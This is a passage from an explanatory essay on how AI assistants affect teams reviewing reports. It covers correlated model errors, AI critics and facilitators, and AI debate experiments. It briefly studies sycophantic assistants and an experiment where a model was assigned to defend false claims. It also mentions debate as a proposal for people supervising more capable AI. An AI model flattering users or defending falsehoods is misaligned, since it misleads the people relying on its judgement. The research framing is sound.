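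Yet talking to the AI brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made them more accurate in tasks with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the AI to push people further apart. Making the AI more sycophantic reduced the benefit, but it still didn't push people further apart than having no AI.

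Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that an agreeable answer can still contain facts and counterarguments the person hadn't considered. This may also explain why the number task had a different result, since there the AI mainly supplied examples that tended to fit the person's guess. If the statistician's assistant agreed that dropping incomplete records is standard but added that this can bias an average, the statistician might well check.

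This makes sycophancy look less dangerous, but it doesn't solve the review team's problem. If a shared assistant draws people with opposite views together, it also removes some of the disagreement that might have helped them find an error. In these tasks, the convergence was beneficial overall because people became more accurate. On the exclusion rule, where the assistant is wrong, it would draw the manager towards the statistician's mistake.

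### When one shared model still helps

A shared model can be worth having if it is much more accurate than the reviewers, but just beating each of them individually isn't enough. In the earlier example, three reviewers each missed 20% of flaws, and half-deferring to an assistant that missed 10% made the team worse. For the team to break even, the assistant could miss no more than about 3%. But if each reviewer working alone missed 60% of flaws, half-deferring to the assistant that missed 10% would cut the team's misses from about 22% to 8%.

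A shared model can even make people's mistakes less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer-diagnosis experiment in which participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time on average. Combining their answers into committees raised this only to 70.5%, about five points below the researchers' benchmark for committees whose members err independently. When participants had AI help during the task, they were individually more accurate, their remaining mistakes were less alike, and combining their answers improved accuracy more.

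This is probably because many participants had been getting the same difficult cases wrong, and the AI helped with those. A shared model helps most when it is good at the cases people tend to get wrong. It is poorly suited to the job-training report, because the missing fact is something the manager knows about this particular programme. General skill in statistics would not tell an assistant how the staff keep their records, although a better assistant might ask.

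Reviewers can also use a shared model for facts and reach the verdict themselves. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tried something similar in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of two policies on some of the conference's papers and reviewers. One policy banned AI entirely, and the other let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to evaluate the work. Average scores were nearly identical, at 3.31 and 3.32, and the conference accepted about 27% of papers under each policy.

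This is mildly reassuring, but average scores can stay the same while reviewers become more alike. The trial measured scores, decisions, confidence, and the length and quality of reviews, not whether a paper's reviewers found different problems. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the responding reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5% of those under the other policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. Some of them weren't sure which uses were allowed.

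Facts are hard to separate from judgements because choosing which facts to report is itself a judgement. If a reviewer asks for a summary of the job-training report, the assistant may leave out a single line about data cleaning. A narrower request is safer, such as asking for a list of every rule that removes people from the analysis and how many each one removes. The assistant that called the exclusion rule reasonable could still report correctly that the rule removed 80 of the 200 participants, all with no earnings record, and the manager would understand why that mattered.

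## Does giving reviewers different models restore independence?

To reduce the risk that one shared assistant misleads all three reviewers of the job-training report, the council could give each reviewer an assistant from a different company. This helps, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Using several models protects mainly against errors peculiar to one of them, and much less against assumptions they share.

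### How alike are different companies' models?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%).

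All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so someone watching for disagreement would have seen none.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most similar pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.60.

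Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Newer measurements give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six leading models chose the better of two AI answers. The correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The table also includes the forecasting models that Spiro tested.

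| What the models did | Average error correlation | Number of opinions | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 9 | 2.18 |
| Chose the better of two answers | 0.44 | 6 | 1.88 |
| Made rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 30 | 1.65 |
| Forecast events | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |

People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates from ten people's answers to each question that a human panel would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent members, about twice the figure for the nine models. This estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it can't show whether colleagues with the same training make the same mistakes. Spiro cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

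The average correlation can also hide how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The gap remained when the pool included only one model per company. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys. The problem is worst in large pools, so it matters less to a team with three assistants.

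### Are better models more alike?

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups. If this continues, giving every reviewer a more capable assistant could make the assistants less independent of one another.

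Mixing strong and weak models may help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model anyone can download) was only 0.07. Such a pair is equivalent to 1.87 independent models, compared with 1.41 for two leading models from different companies. But the open-weight models were less accurate on that task, and these figures don't account for accuracy. On a second set of questions, the leading models had little advantage, so the best mix probably depends on the work.

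### What this means for three reviewers

In the earlier example, where any one of three reviewers could block approval, the team let through 0.8% of flaws without AI and 2.25% when each reviewer adopted a shared assistant's verdict half the time. Now suppose each reviewer defers just as often to a different assistant, which also misses 10% of flaws. If the assistants' mistakes were independent, the team would let through 0.34% of flaws, which is better than working without AI. But suppose the assistants always give the same verdict on a random 40% of flaws and make independent mistakes on the rest. Their error correlation is then 0.4, close to the first two figures in the table, and the share of flaws that gets through is:

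0.4 × 2.25% + 0.6 × 0.34% = 1.1%

In this example, using different models halves the number of missed flaws, but the team still does worse than it would without AI. The assistants would improve on the team's unaided work only if their error correlation were below about 0.24. These figures are invented, and better assistants would change the result.

### Repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI

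In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment on independent programming, using AI agents instead of students. They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case entry test.

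On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. One version failed 10,469 times and accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance. Within each language, Ron and colleagues found that joint failures were between 17.5 and 155 times as common as expected.

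Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle. This mistake appeared in versions written in all three languages. Of 158 pairs in which the versions came from different agent systems and both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

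Ron and colleagues then combined the versions into every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the technique is useful. Without the single worst version, however, the first average would have been about 173. Voting removes a mistake only when just one of the three versions makes it. Even the worst group failed only 419 times, but the 95th percentile barely changed, from 429 failures for single versions to 419 for groups.

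Choosing a better system might have helped more than mixing systems, since none of the 11 versions from OpenAI's Codex that entered the main test ever failed. But all of this comes from one specification, and Codex might do worse on another.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Yet these single-model groups were more reliable overall, at 94%, presumably because the strongest models produced more of them.

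Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made hardly any difference. Telling a model to be creative therefore doesn't seem to be a good substitute for using a different model.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict Goel and colleagues. But Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, while Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones. Both results could be right if strong models resemble each other but differ from weak ones, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* suggests.

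### Two people, two AIs or one of each

Reviewers of a report may notice quite different problems, whereas a program either passes a test or fails it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own referees and the rest from three AI agents, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

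The researchers also compared each criticism of a paper with every criticism other reviewers made of it. An AI judged whether each pair made the same point about the same part of the paper, and the researchers corrected the totals for the AI's estimated error rate.

| Reviewers compared | Pairs of criticisms making the same point |
|---|---|
| Two people | 3.4% |
| A person and an AI | 5.1% |
| Two AIs | 20.9% |

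The sixfold difference between two AIs and two people is partly due to review length. If two reviewers each list four criticisms and share two of them, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they each list eight and share four, only 4 of 64 match, or about 6%. Human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms and AI reviews about four, which would roughly double the AI figure but not explain the whole difference. The three agents also had the same instructions and tools, which may have made their reviews more alike.

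Replacing one human reviewer with an AI seems to reduce the variety of criticism only slightly. On average, one AI raised 27% of the points in a human review, and a second human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. But three AIs together raised only 46% of a human reviewer's points. A team is therefore likely to get more varied criticism from a person and an AI working separately than from two AIs.

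The scientists' most common complaint was that the AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. One reviewer criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep internal. Another company's model may well make the same mistake.

### Showing one reviewer several opinions

A team could also show each reviewer several AI opinions. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this in an online experiment with 348 people. Participants read short profiles and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime or would want a second date. They gave an initial answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

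People with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one on two of the three tasks. For example, they predicted income correctly 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6%. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs made people too willing to follow them. In the income task with three advisers, participants who began with the right answer when most of the AIs were wrong kept it only 21% of the time if the AIs were unanimous, but 60% if one AI dissented. Dissent also made people less likely to accept correct advice. Participants who began with a wrong answer when most of the AIs were right switched 90% of the time after unanimous advice, but only 46% after a split.

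When one of five AI advisers dissented, participants switched to the majority's answer significantly less often in the crime and dating tasks. When the AIs split three to two, their advice didn't improve accuracy, and some participants said the disagreement confused them.

Tsuchiya and Baba didn't control when the AI advisers agreed, so the unanimous cases may have been easier or different in other ways. The advisers were also simple statistical models chosen to give varied predictions, with GPT-4o writing their explanations. Chatbots that share mistakes would agree more often when wrong, so people might get less protection from dissent.

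### How much disagreement to expect

A reviewer who sees several AIs disagree may conclude that none of them is reliable, although good, independent advisers often disagree too. To work out how often, Sasahara and colleagues use a version of Condorcet's theorem in which K advisers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is independently right with probability p and wrong with probability q, which is 1 − p. They call a panel split if at least two advisers are on each side:

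chance of a split = 1 − pᴷ − Kqpᴷ⁻¹ − Kpqᴷ⁻¹ − qᴷ

The four subtracted terms are the chances that all the advisers are right, exactly one is wrong, exactly one is right, and all are wrong. If five advisers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time and the panel splits three to two 26% of the time.

As the panel grows, a correct majority and a split both become almost certain, but at different rates. The chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly in proportion to pᴷ, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly in proportion to (2√(pq))ᴷ. These rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), so p = 4q = 0.8. Below that accuracy, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time and the panel splits 95% of the time.

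A reviewer should still consider how close the vote is. If those 14 advisers split eight to six, the chance that the majority is right falls to 84.5%. That is some reason for caution, but the majority's answer is still the best guess.

Kohli's nine models agreed more often than independent ones would. Each was right about 68% of the time, so if they had been independent, all nine would have been right on only about 3% of the sentence pairs. Instead, all nine were right on 29%. Easy questions probably explain part of the difference, but the models were still wrong 9% of the time when they were unanimous.

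### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Models from different companies also vary greatly in quality. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. When simply asked for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. More detailed instructions narrowed the gap, but a team that picks models from three companies for variety could still leave one reviewer with a much weaker assistant.

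When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the astrophysics papers with the same detailed instructions, letting it run code and use other tools raised its detection of mathematical errors from 55% to 71% and of numerical errors from 79% to 91%. Tools didn't improve its detection of general problems, such as contradictions between a paper's methods and results.

The researchers' own system had to retrieve the papers an author cited and compare them with the author's claims. In astrophysics, it caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature well. An outside source therefore seems to help most when it supplies information the model hasn't learned.

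Companies train their models on much of the same public material, so using models from different companies removes only some of the reasons for shared errors. Ghanem argues that some checks differ in kind from a second model's opinion. A program that detects memory errors doesn't depend on a model's idea of normal code, and neither does a computer-checked mathematical proof. These checks' main weakness is that they cover only the kinds of error they were designed for.

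Tests and proofs also can't show whether the instructions were right. Suppose the council's specification said to leave out anyone with no earnings record. A test could confirm that the analysis does this, and a proof could show that it does so for any data, but the report would still be wrong. Tests that an AI writes for its own analysis can have the same problem, because the AI may assume the exclusion rule is correct when it writes them.

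Source data can expose this mistake, because the programme's enrolment list and the tax files would show who is missing from the average. Those records can also contain errors, but not errors caused by an AI model's approach to data cleaning.

The council could still use a second company's model to look for misread tables or faulty calculations, which it may well catch. To check the exclusion rule, the council would do better to have someone compare the report with the enrolment list, whichever assistants the reviewers use.

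## Can an AI system play the dissenter?

An AI model that gives poor second opinions might still be a useful critic. People who play devil's advocate may annoy their colleagues or run out of things to say, but an AI system has no friendships to protect and doesn't get tired. Experiments suggest that AI critics and facilitators sometimes help groups make better decisions, and that people judge more accurately after reading a debate between two AI models. In all of these experiments, though, somebody had already narrowed the question to two or three options, which is rarely the case when people review a finished report.

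### Attacking the AI or attacking the majority

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. They had 120 groups of two or three people predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from a simple AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted.

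The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences from its training data. In the cases the groups discussed, it was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the rest, GPT-3.5 argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept replying to members who agreed with its target. Of the four versions, only the one that argued against RiskComp and kept replying significantly improved accuracy. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have argued the minority's case badly, or that people became less willing to talk when it challenged them.

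This is weak evidence for the successful version. Its result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and testing four versions made it more likely that one would succeed by chance. The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants included in RiskComp's training data. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong, which is what a review team would most want. GPT-3.5 had no information about which defendants were missing from the training data, so it couldn't tell groups when to be suspicious.

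The groups with the successful advocate were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. Chiang and colleagues think the constant argument made people uncomfortable. An organisation that chooses an AI critic by asking teams how well they worked together might therefore reject the only one that helped.

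Participants also lost patience with advocates that repeated themselves. One wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own."

### Two experiments on AI facilitators

An AI system can also help a group talk without arguing against anything. Córdova and colleagues tested this with the hiring task described at the start, in which three people each hold different facts about three candidates. GPT-5 read the chat and, after new messages, scored how much the group needed a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it wrote the corresponding message. In some groups everyone saw the same messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

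Both the private and the shared facilitator raised the share of groups that made the right decision from 32.6% to 56.5%. Devil's advocacy may have contributed little to this large improvement. Nearly every participant in the assisted groups received a summary, but only 56% of those with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one received devil's advocacy. No group received only one kind of help, so the experiment can't show which kind worked.

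Some of the improvement may also have come from groups agreeing more often. A group's decision counted as right only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Assisted groups sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement than unassisted groups that talked as much, and they were much more likely to vote unanimously.

Córdova and colleagues also worked out whether the facts each member had read or heard by the end made the right candidate look best. In 19 groups, they did so for no one. Of these, only one of the eight unassisted groups chose the right candidate unanimously, compared with six of the 11 assisted groups. The numbers are tiny, but better sharing of facts can't easily explain those six successes.

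More agreement was likely to help in this task because each member's facts favoured a different candidate. One member therefore started with facts that pointed to the right candidate, and a group that resolved its differences had a reasonable chance of choosing that candidate. More agreement would not help three reviewers who have all accepted the same exclusion rule.

An earlier, larger experiment found no improvement in decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. This time, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and track pros and cons. It was not instructed to play devil's advocate.

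GPT-4o got people to share more information. Groups with its help mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unassisted groups. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of unassisted groups. But 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of unassisted groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and 30% of groups with a human facilitator.

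The groups often had enough information but didn't use it. Alsobay and colleagues calculated which city each group would have chosen if it had counted the good and bad points its members mentioned. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 63% would have picked the best city, nearly three times as many as did.

A devil's advocate might have helped here by making groups compare their favourite with the alternatives. That could be why Córdova and colleagues got a better result, but they also used a newer model and smaller groups, told participants exactly how to identify the best candidate, and paid them a bonus for choosing correctly. Agreement also had more room to raise the score in their experiment, since all the members already reported the same decision in about 90% of Alsobay and colleagues' groups.

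Neither facilitator knew which option was right. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator couldn't see the candidates' ratings, except where participants mentioned them in the chat. This suggests that a team could share one model more safely by showing it only the reviewers' discussion, not the report. The model then couldn't give all three reviewers its own mistaken view of the report, although it could still steer what they talk about.

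However, GPT-5's instructions listed the subjects that only one member knew about, such as a candidate's teaching or funding. A real team seldom has such a list. If the council had known that only the programme's manager understood the earnings records, it could have asked the manager about them.

### Speaking for a junior colleague

Team members sometimes notice a problem but are afraid to mention it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could help. The study put 96 Korean participants into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" to make business decisions, such as whom to promote. The instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. The juniors believed that part of their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them.

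Each group made one decision without AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send GPT-4o a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this, and because GPT-4o also posted its own counterarguments, they couldn't tell that any of its objections came from a person.

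When GPT-4o posted only its own counterarguments, juniors rated the decision process at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without AI. One junior said its objections made them feel less like the only person who stood out. But juniors didn't feel significantly safer about disagreeing. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reported similar results from 12 groups. The juniors' scores match so closely that both papers probably describe the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

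Passing on the juniors' objections anonymously made them feel less safe, the opposite of what was intended. Their ratings of how safe they felt fell by about 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, and their rating of the process fell to 2.9. They typed more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but the increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they sent no more messages. There is therefore little support for the claim that anonymous relaying increases participation.

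Interviews suggest that juniors disliked it partly because they watched the group pass over their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also had to wait for GPT-4o's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. Some disliked how it reworded their views, and some weren't sure who would be responsible if its arguments changed the decision.

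Lee and colleagues can't show whether either method led to better decisions, since the tasks had no right answer. About 80% of the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference.

Relaying an objection through an AI assistant would especially weaken it when it depends on something the dissenter knows first-hand. Suppose a clerk on the job-training programme knows why some earnings records are missing. If an assistant asks whether the missing people might be unemployed, the reviewers may think this is just another stock question. If the clerk explains the reason in person, the reviewers are more likely to believe it and can ask for details. The assistant could say that the information came from an unnamed colleague, but on a small team everyone might guess who it was.

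### Debate and consultancy

In the experiments on AI critics, the AI attacked one position, whereas in debate experiments two AIs argue for opposed answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

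*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject, such as American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned a side and given three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Everyone then chose again.

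| How people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote of three people, after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's judgement, but individuals were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The 92 people who read a debate finished about nine points ahead of the 80 who had a consultant, but that gap could be due to chance. The debate group's advantage is clearer in how much its members' judgement improved.

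Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after debate, but did not make them more accurate. The researchers chose which statement the consultant defended, whereas an ordinary assistant would usually try to give the right answer, so the result doesn't mean that asking an AI for advice is useless. Consultancy is a better model of what happens when an assistant defends a mistake.

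The researchers formed 72 groups afterwards from people who had read debates on the same question, then combined their answers, so the votes didn't come from real panels. A simple majority vote was correct in 45 groups and a vote weighted by confidence in 47, which is a very small advantage. There is still some reason to expect weighting to help, because 74% of people who said they were at least 75% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis.

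In another experiment, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. The debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, but after the discussion their accuracy was 62.2%. About as many people switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right. They had probably already seen the best arguments, since everyone in a group had read about the same question and had no private facts to add. Reviewers who know different things about a report might gain more from discussing it.

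Replacing the human judges with AI models gave less consistent results. When GPT-5.2 judged the debates, its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop wasn't quite statistically significant.

### When debate has helped before

Earlier experiments on debate also had mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates also helped weaker AI judges when only the debaters could read the text.

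Debate helped less reliably when the debaters had no private text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Ethan Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that it helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

So debate seems to work best when the debaters know something useful that the judge doesn't. That fits the newer experiment, in which Claude presumably knew much more about supersonic flight than most of the participants. The job-training report is the opposite case, because the manager knows how staff keep the earnings records and the debaters have only the report.

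### Why two copies of one model can help

A debate between two copies of the same model helped people, even though the copies should share nearly all their blind spots.

The participants' changes of mind suggest an explanation. These counts come from the percentages the researchers reported:

| Set-up | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
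| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Far fewer people abandoned a right answer under debate than under consultancy, though debate didn't correct a larger share of mistaken people. A lone consultant defending a false statement could talk people out of the truth, but in a debate the other copy defended the truth.

The two copies don't need independent opinions, because the researchers gave them opposite sides. One copy always had to argue for the truth, whatever the model would have said if asked. It may therefore matter that people see both cases, rather than that the cases come from different models.

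The experiment doesn't prove this, because people who read a debate saw arguments from two debaters instead of one and didn't have to think of questions to ask. It also didn't test a debate between different models, which might have helped more, or a single answer that set out the best case for each side. If such an answer worked as well as a debate, a reviewer could get the same benefit by asking an ordinary assistant to argue both ways. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that even an agreeable AI can improve decisions by supplying counterarguments gives some reason to think it might.

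Helping reviewers keep their right answers would be valuable to a review team. Suppose the programme's manager suspects that the exclusion rule is wrong and asks an assistant about it, and the assistant defends the rule as standard practice. The manager might drop the objection, but would be less likely to after also reading a case against the rule, even if the same model wrote both.

### A flaw that neither debater sees

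In the debate experiment, the researchers chose the question and wrote both answers, one of which was always right. A team reviewing a report, however, first has to work out what to argue about.

Suppose the council asks two debaters whether the programme raised earnings. One cites the $600 advantage for people who took the training. The other raises the usual objections about sample size and the comparison group. They can argue well for three rounds without mentioning the exclusion rule, and the reviewers will choose a winner on other grounds. If the debater attacking the report wins, the team may reach the right verdict for the wrong reason and then approve a larger study with the same mistake.

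The result might be quite different if someone asked, "Should the average leave out people with no earnings record?" The debater opposing the rule would have to look for a reason to include them. It would probably suggest that they could be unemployed, even if the same model had called the rule reasonable when asked for its opinion.

The chance that a debate exposes a particular flaw can be written as:

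chance of exposing the flaw = q × f × j

Here q is the chance that the debate covers the flawed choice, f is the chance that a debater then finds the right objection, and j is the chance that the reviewers accept it. If q is 10%, f is 80% and j is 70%, the debate exposes the flaw 5.6% of the time. A perfect debater would increase this only to 7%. Raising q to 50% instead would increase it to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they show why improving the debater may help less than choosing a question that makes the debate more likely to cover the flawed choice.

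A team could hold a debate about every choice in the report, but then it would have to judge many objections to sound work. Suppose the report contains one bad choice and 40 sound ones. If reviewers judged each debate as accurately as individuals did in the experiment, they would wrongly reject about 17 of the sound choices. Reviewers who know the subject should do better, but they would need to check the facts, not just pick the better argument.

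A debate also may not help people much with questions it doesn't cover. In one of the experiments, participants read a debate about one question and then answered another on the same general subject. They answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

Even when they debate the right question, debaters can't supply a fact that neither of them has. They could suggest that people with no earnings record might be unemployed, but only someone who knew the programme could confirm it. The manager might do that after reading the suggestion. If the manager isn't one of the judges, the suggestion will remain a guess unless someone checks the tax files.

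### Does dissent from an AI count as authentic?

An AI that follows an instruction to attack a report is a devil's advocate, not an authentic dissenter, however convincing it sounds. Chiang and colleagues hoped that language models could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without putting any colleague in an awkward position. But they told GPT-3.5 what to attack, and they later suggested that a lack of authenticity was one reason it failed to persuade majorities.

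Nemeth found that people thought less openly when an experimenter had asked for the dissent, even if the dissenter believed it. Reviewers who know someone told an AI to object may react the same way. None of these experiments compared an AI's assigned objections with ones it raised unprompted, or with the same objections from a person who believed them.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o relayed juniors' messages to seniors. The objections were sincere but appeared to come from a machine, and some seniors dismissed them for that reason. This suggests that people's beliefs about the source of an objection can matter as much as whether anyone really holds it. However, the experiment didn't test how seniors would have treated the same messages under the juniors' names.

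Whether or not an AI has beliefs, the fact that it objects to a report is better evidence of a flaw if it wasn't told to object. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports have a serious flaw. If the team tells an assistant to attack every report, it will object to all 100, so the fact that it objected to a particular report is no evidence that the report is flawed. If the team asks whether each report is sound, the assistant might object to 12 of the 20 flawed reports and 8 of the 80 sound ones. A report it objects to would then have a 60% chance of being seriously flawed.

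An unassigned objection is therefore a better warning than an assigned one, but an assistant that sees no problem with the exclusion rule won't object unless asked to. An assigned critic has to look for problems, and might ask whom the rule removes.

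## How could a review team combine these procedures and test the result?

An assigned critic might ask whom the exclusion rule removes, but the council would still depend on someone thinking of the right question. Combining several procedures could improve its chances of finding a flaw, since reviewers might catch with one what they missed with another. Nobody seems to have tested such a combination as a whole. The plan below is an inference from separate findings, most of them about people who weren't reviewing AI-written reports, so a team that adopts it should measure whether it works.

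### A full procedure for the job-training report

1. Before anyone opens the report, the programme's manager and the statistician write down what it must do to be accepted. One criterion might be that average earnings cover all 200 people who took the training.
2. All three reviewers receive the report at the same time. Each one checks it against the criteria and records a verdict with reasons, without using an assistant or talking to the others.
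3. Reviewers may then consult an assistant. They log which model they used, what they asked and whether the answer changed their mind. Their first verdicts stay on file.
4. A coordinator reveals all the verdicts, reasons and logs at once, and the reviewers meet to discuss them.
5. For any figure that could change the council's decision, someone who hasn't seen the report or the verdicts makes a blind check. Here, that person calculates average earnings from the enrolment list and the tax files.
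6. Before the vote, a named official answers each remaining objection in writing and states how the main result would change if the objection were right.

The exclusion rule would probably fail at the second step, because the report's average covers only 120 people. If all three reviewers overlooked this, the blind check would give an average of $1,200 instead of the report's $2,000, and somebody would have to explain the difference. The sixth step is included because organisations have often received good objections that nobody was required to answer.

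The council can use the log to judge how much weight to give the approvals. Suppose the statistician and the finance officer both began as "unsure" and changed to "approve" after asking the same assistant. Their two approvals then rest on one piece of advice. Enke and Zimmermann's participants often ignored this kind of overlap even when they knew about it, so the coordinator should state it plainly at the top of the file.

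A log is accurate only if reviewers fill it in honestly. Some of the conference referees who were banned from using AI later admitted using it. People may report their AI use more truthfully when it is permitted, but that is a guess.

The steps could also interfere with each other. Reviewers who know that someone else will recalculate the main figure may read less carefully, as some nurses seem to have done when they were the first of two checkers. A list of criteria can narrow people's attention to what is on it, so the form for the second step should end with an open question about anything else that looks wrong.

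### Why the criteria have to come from outside the model

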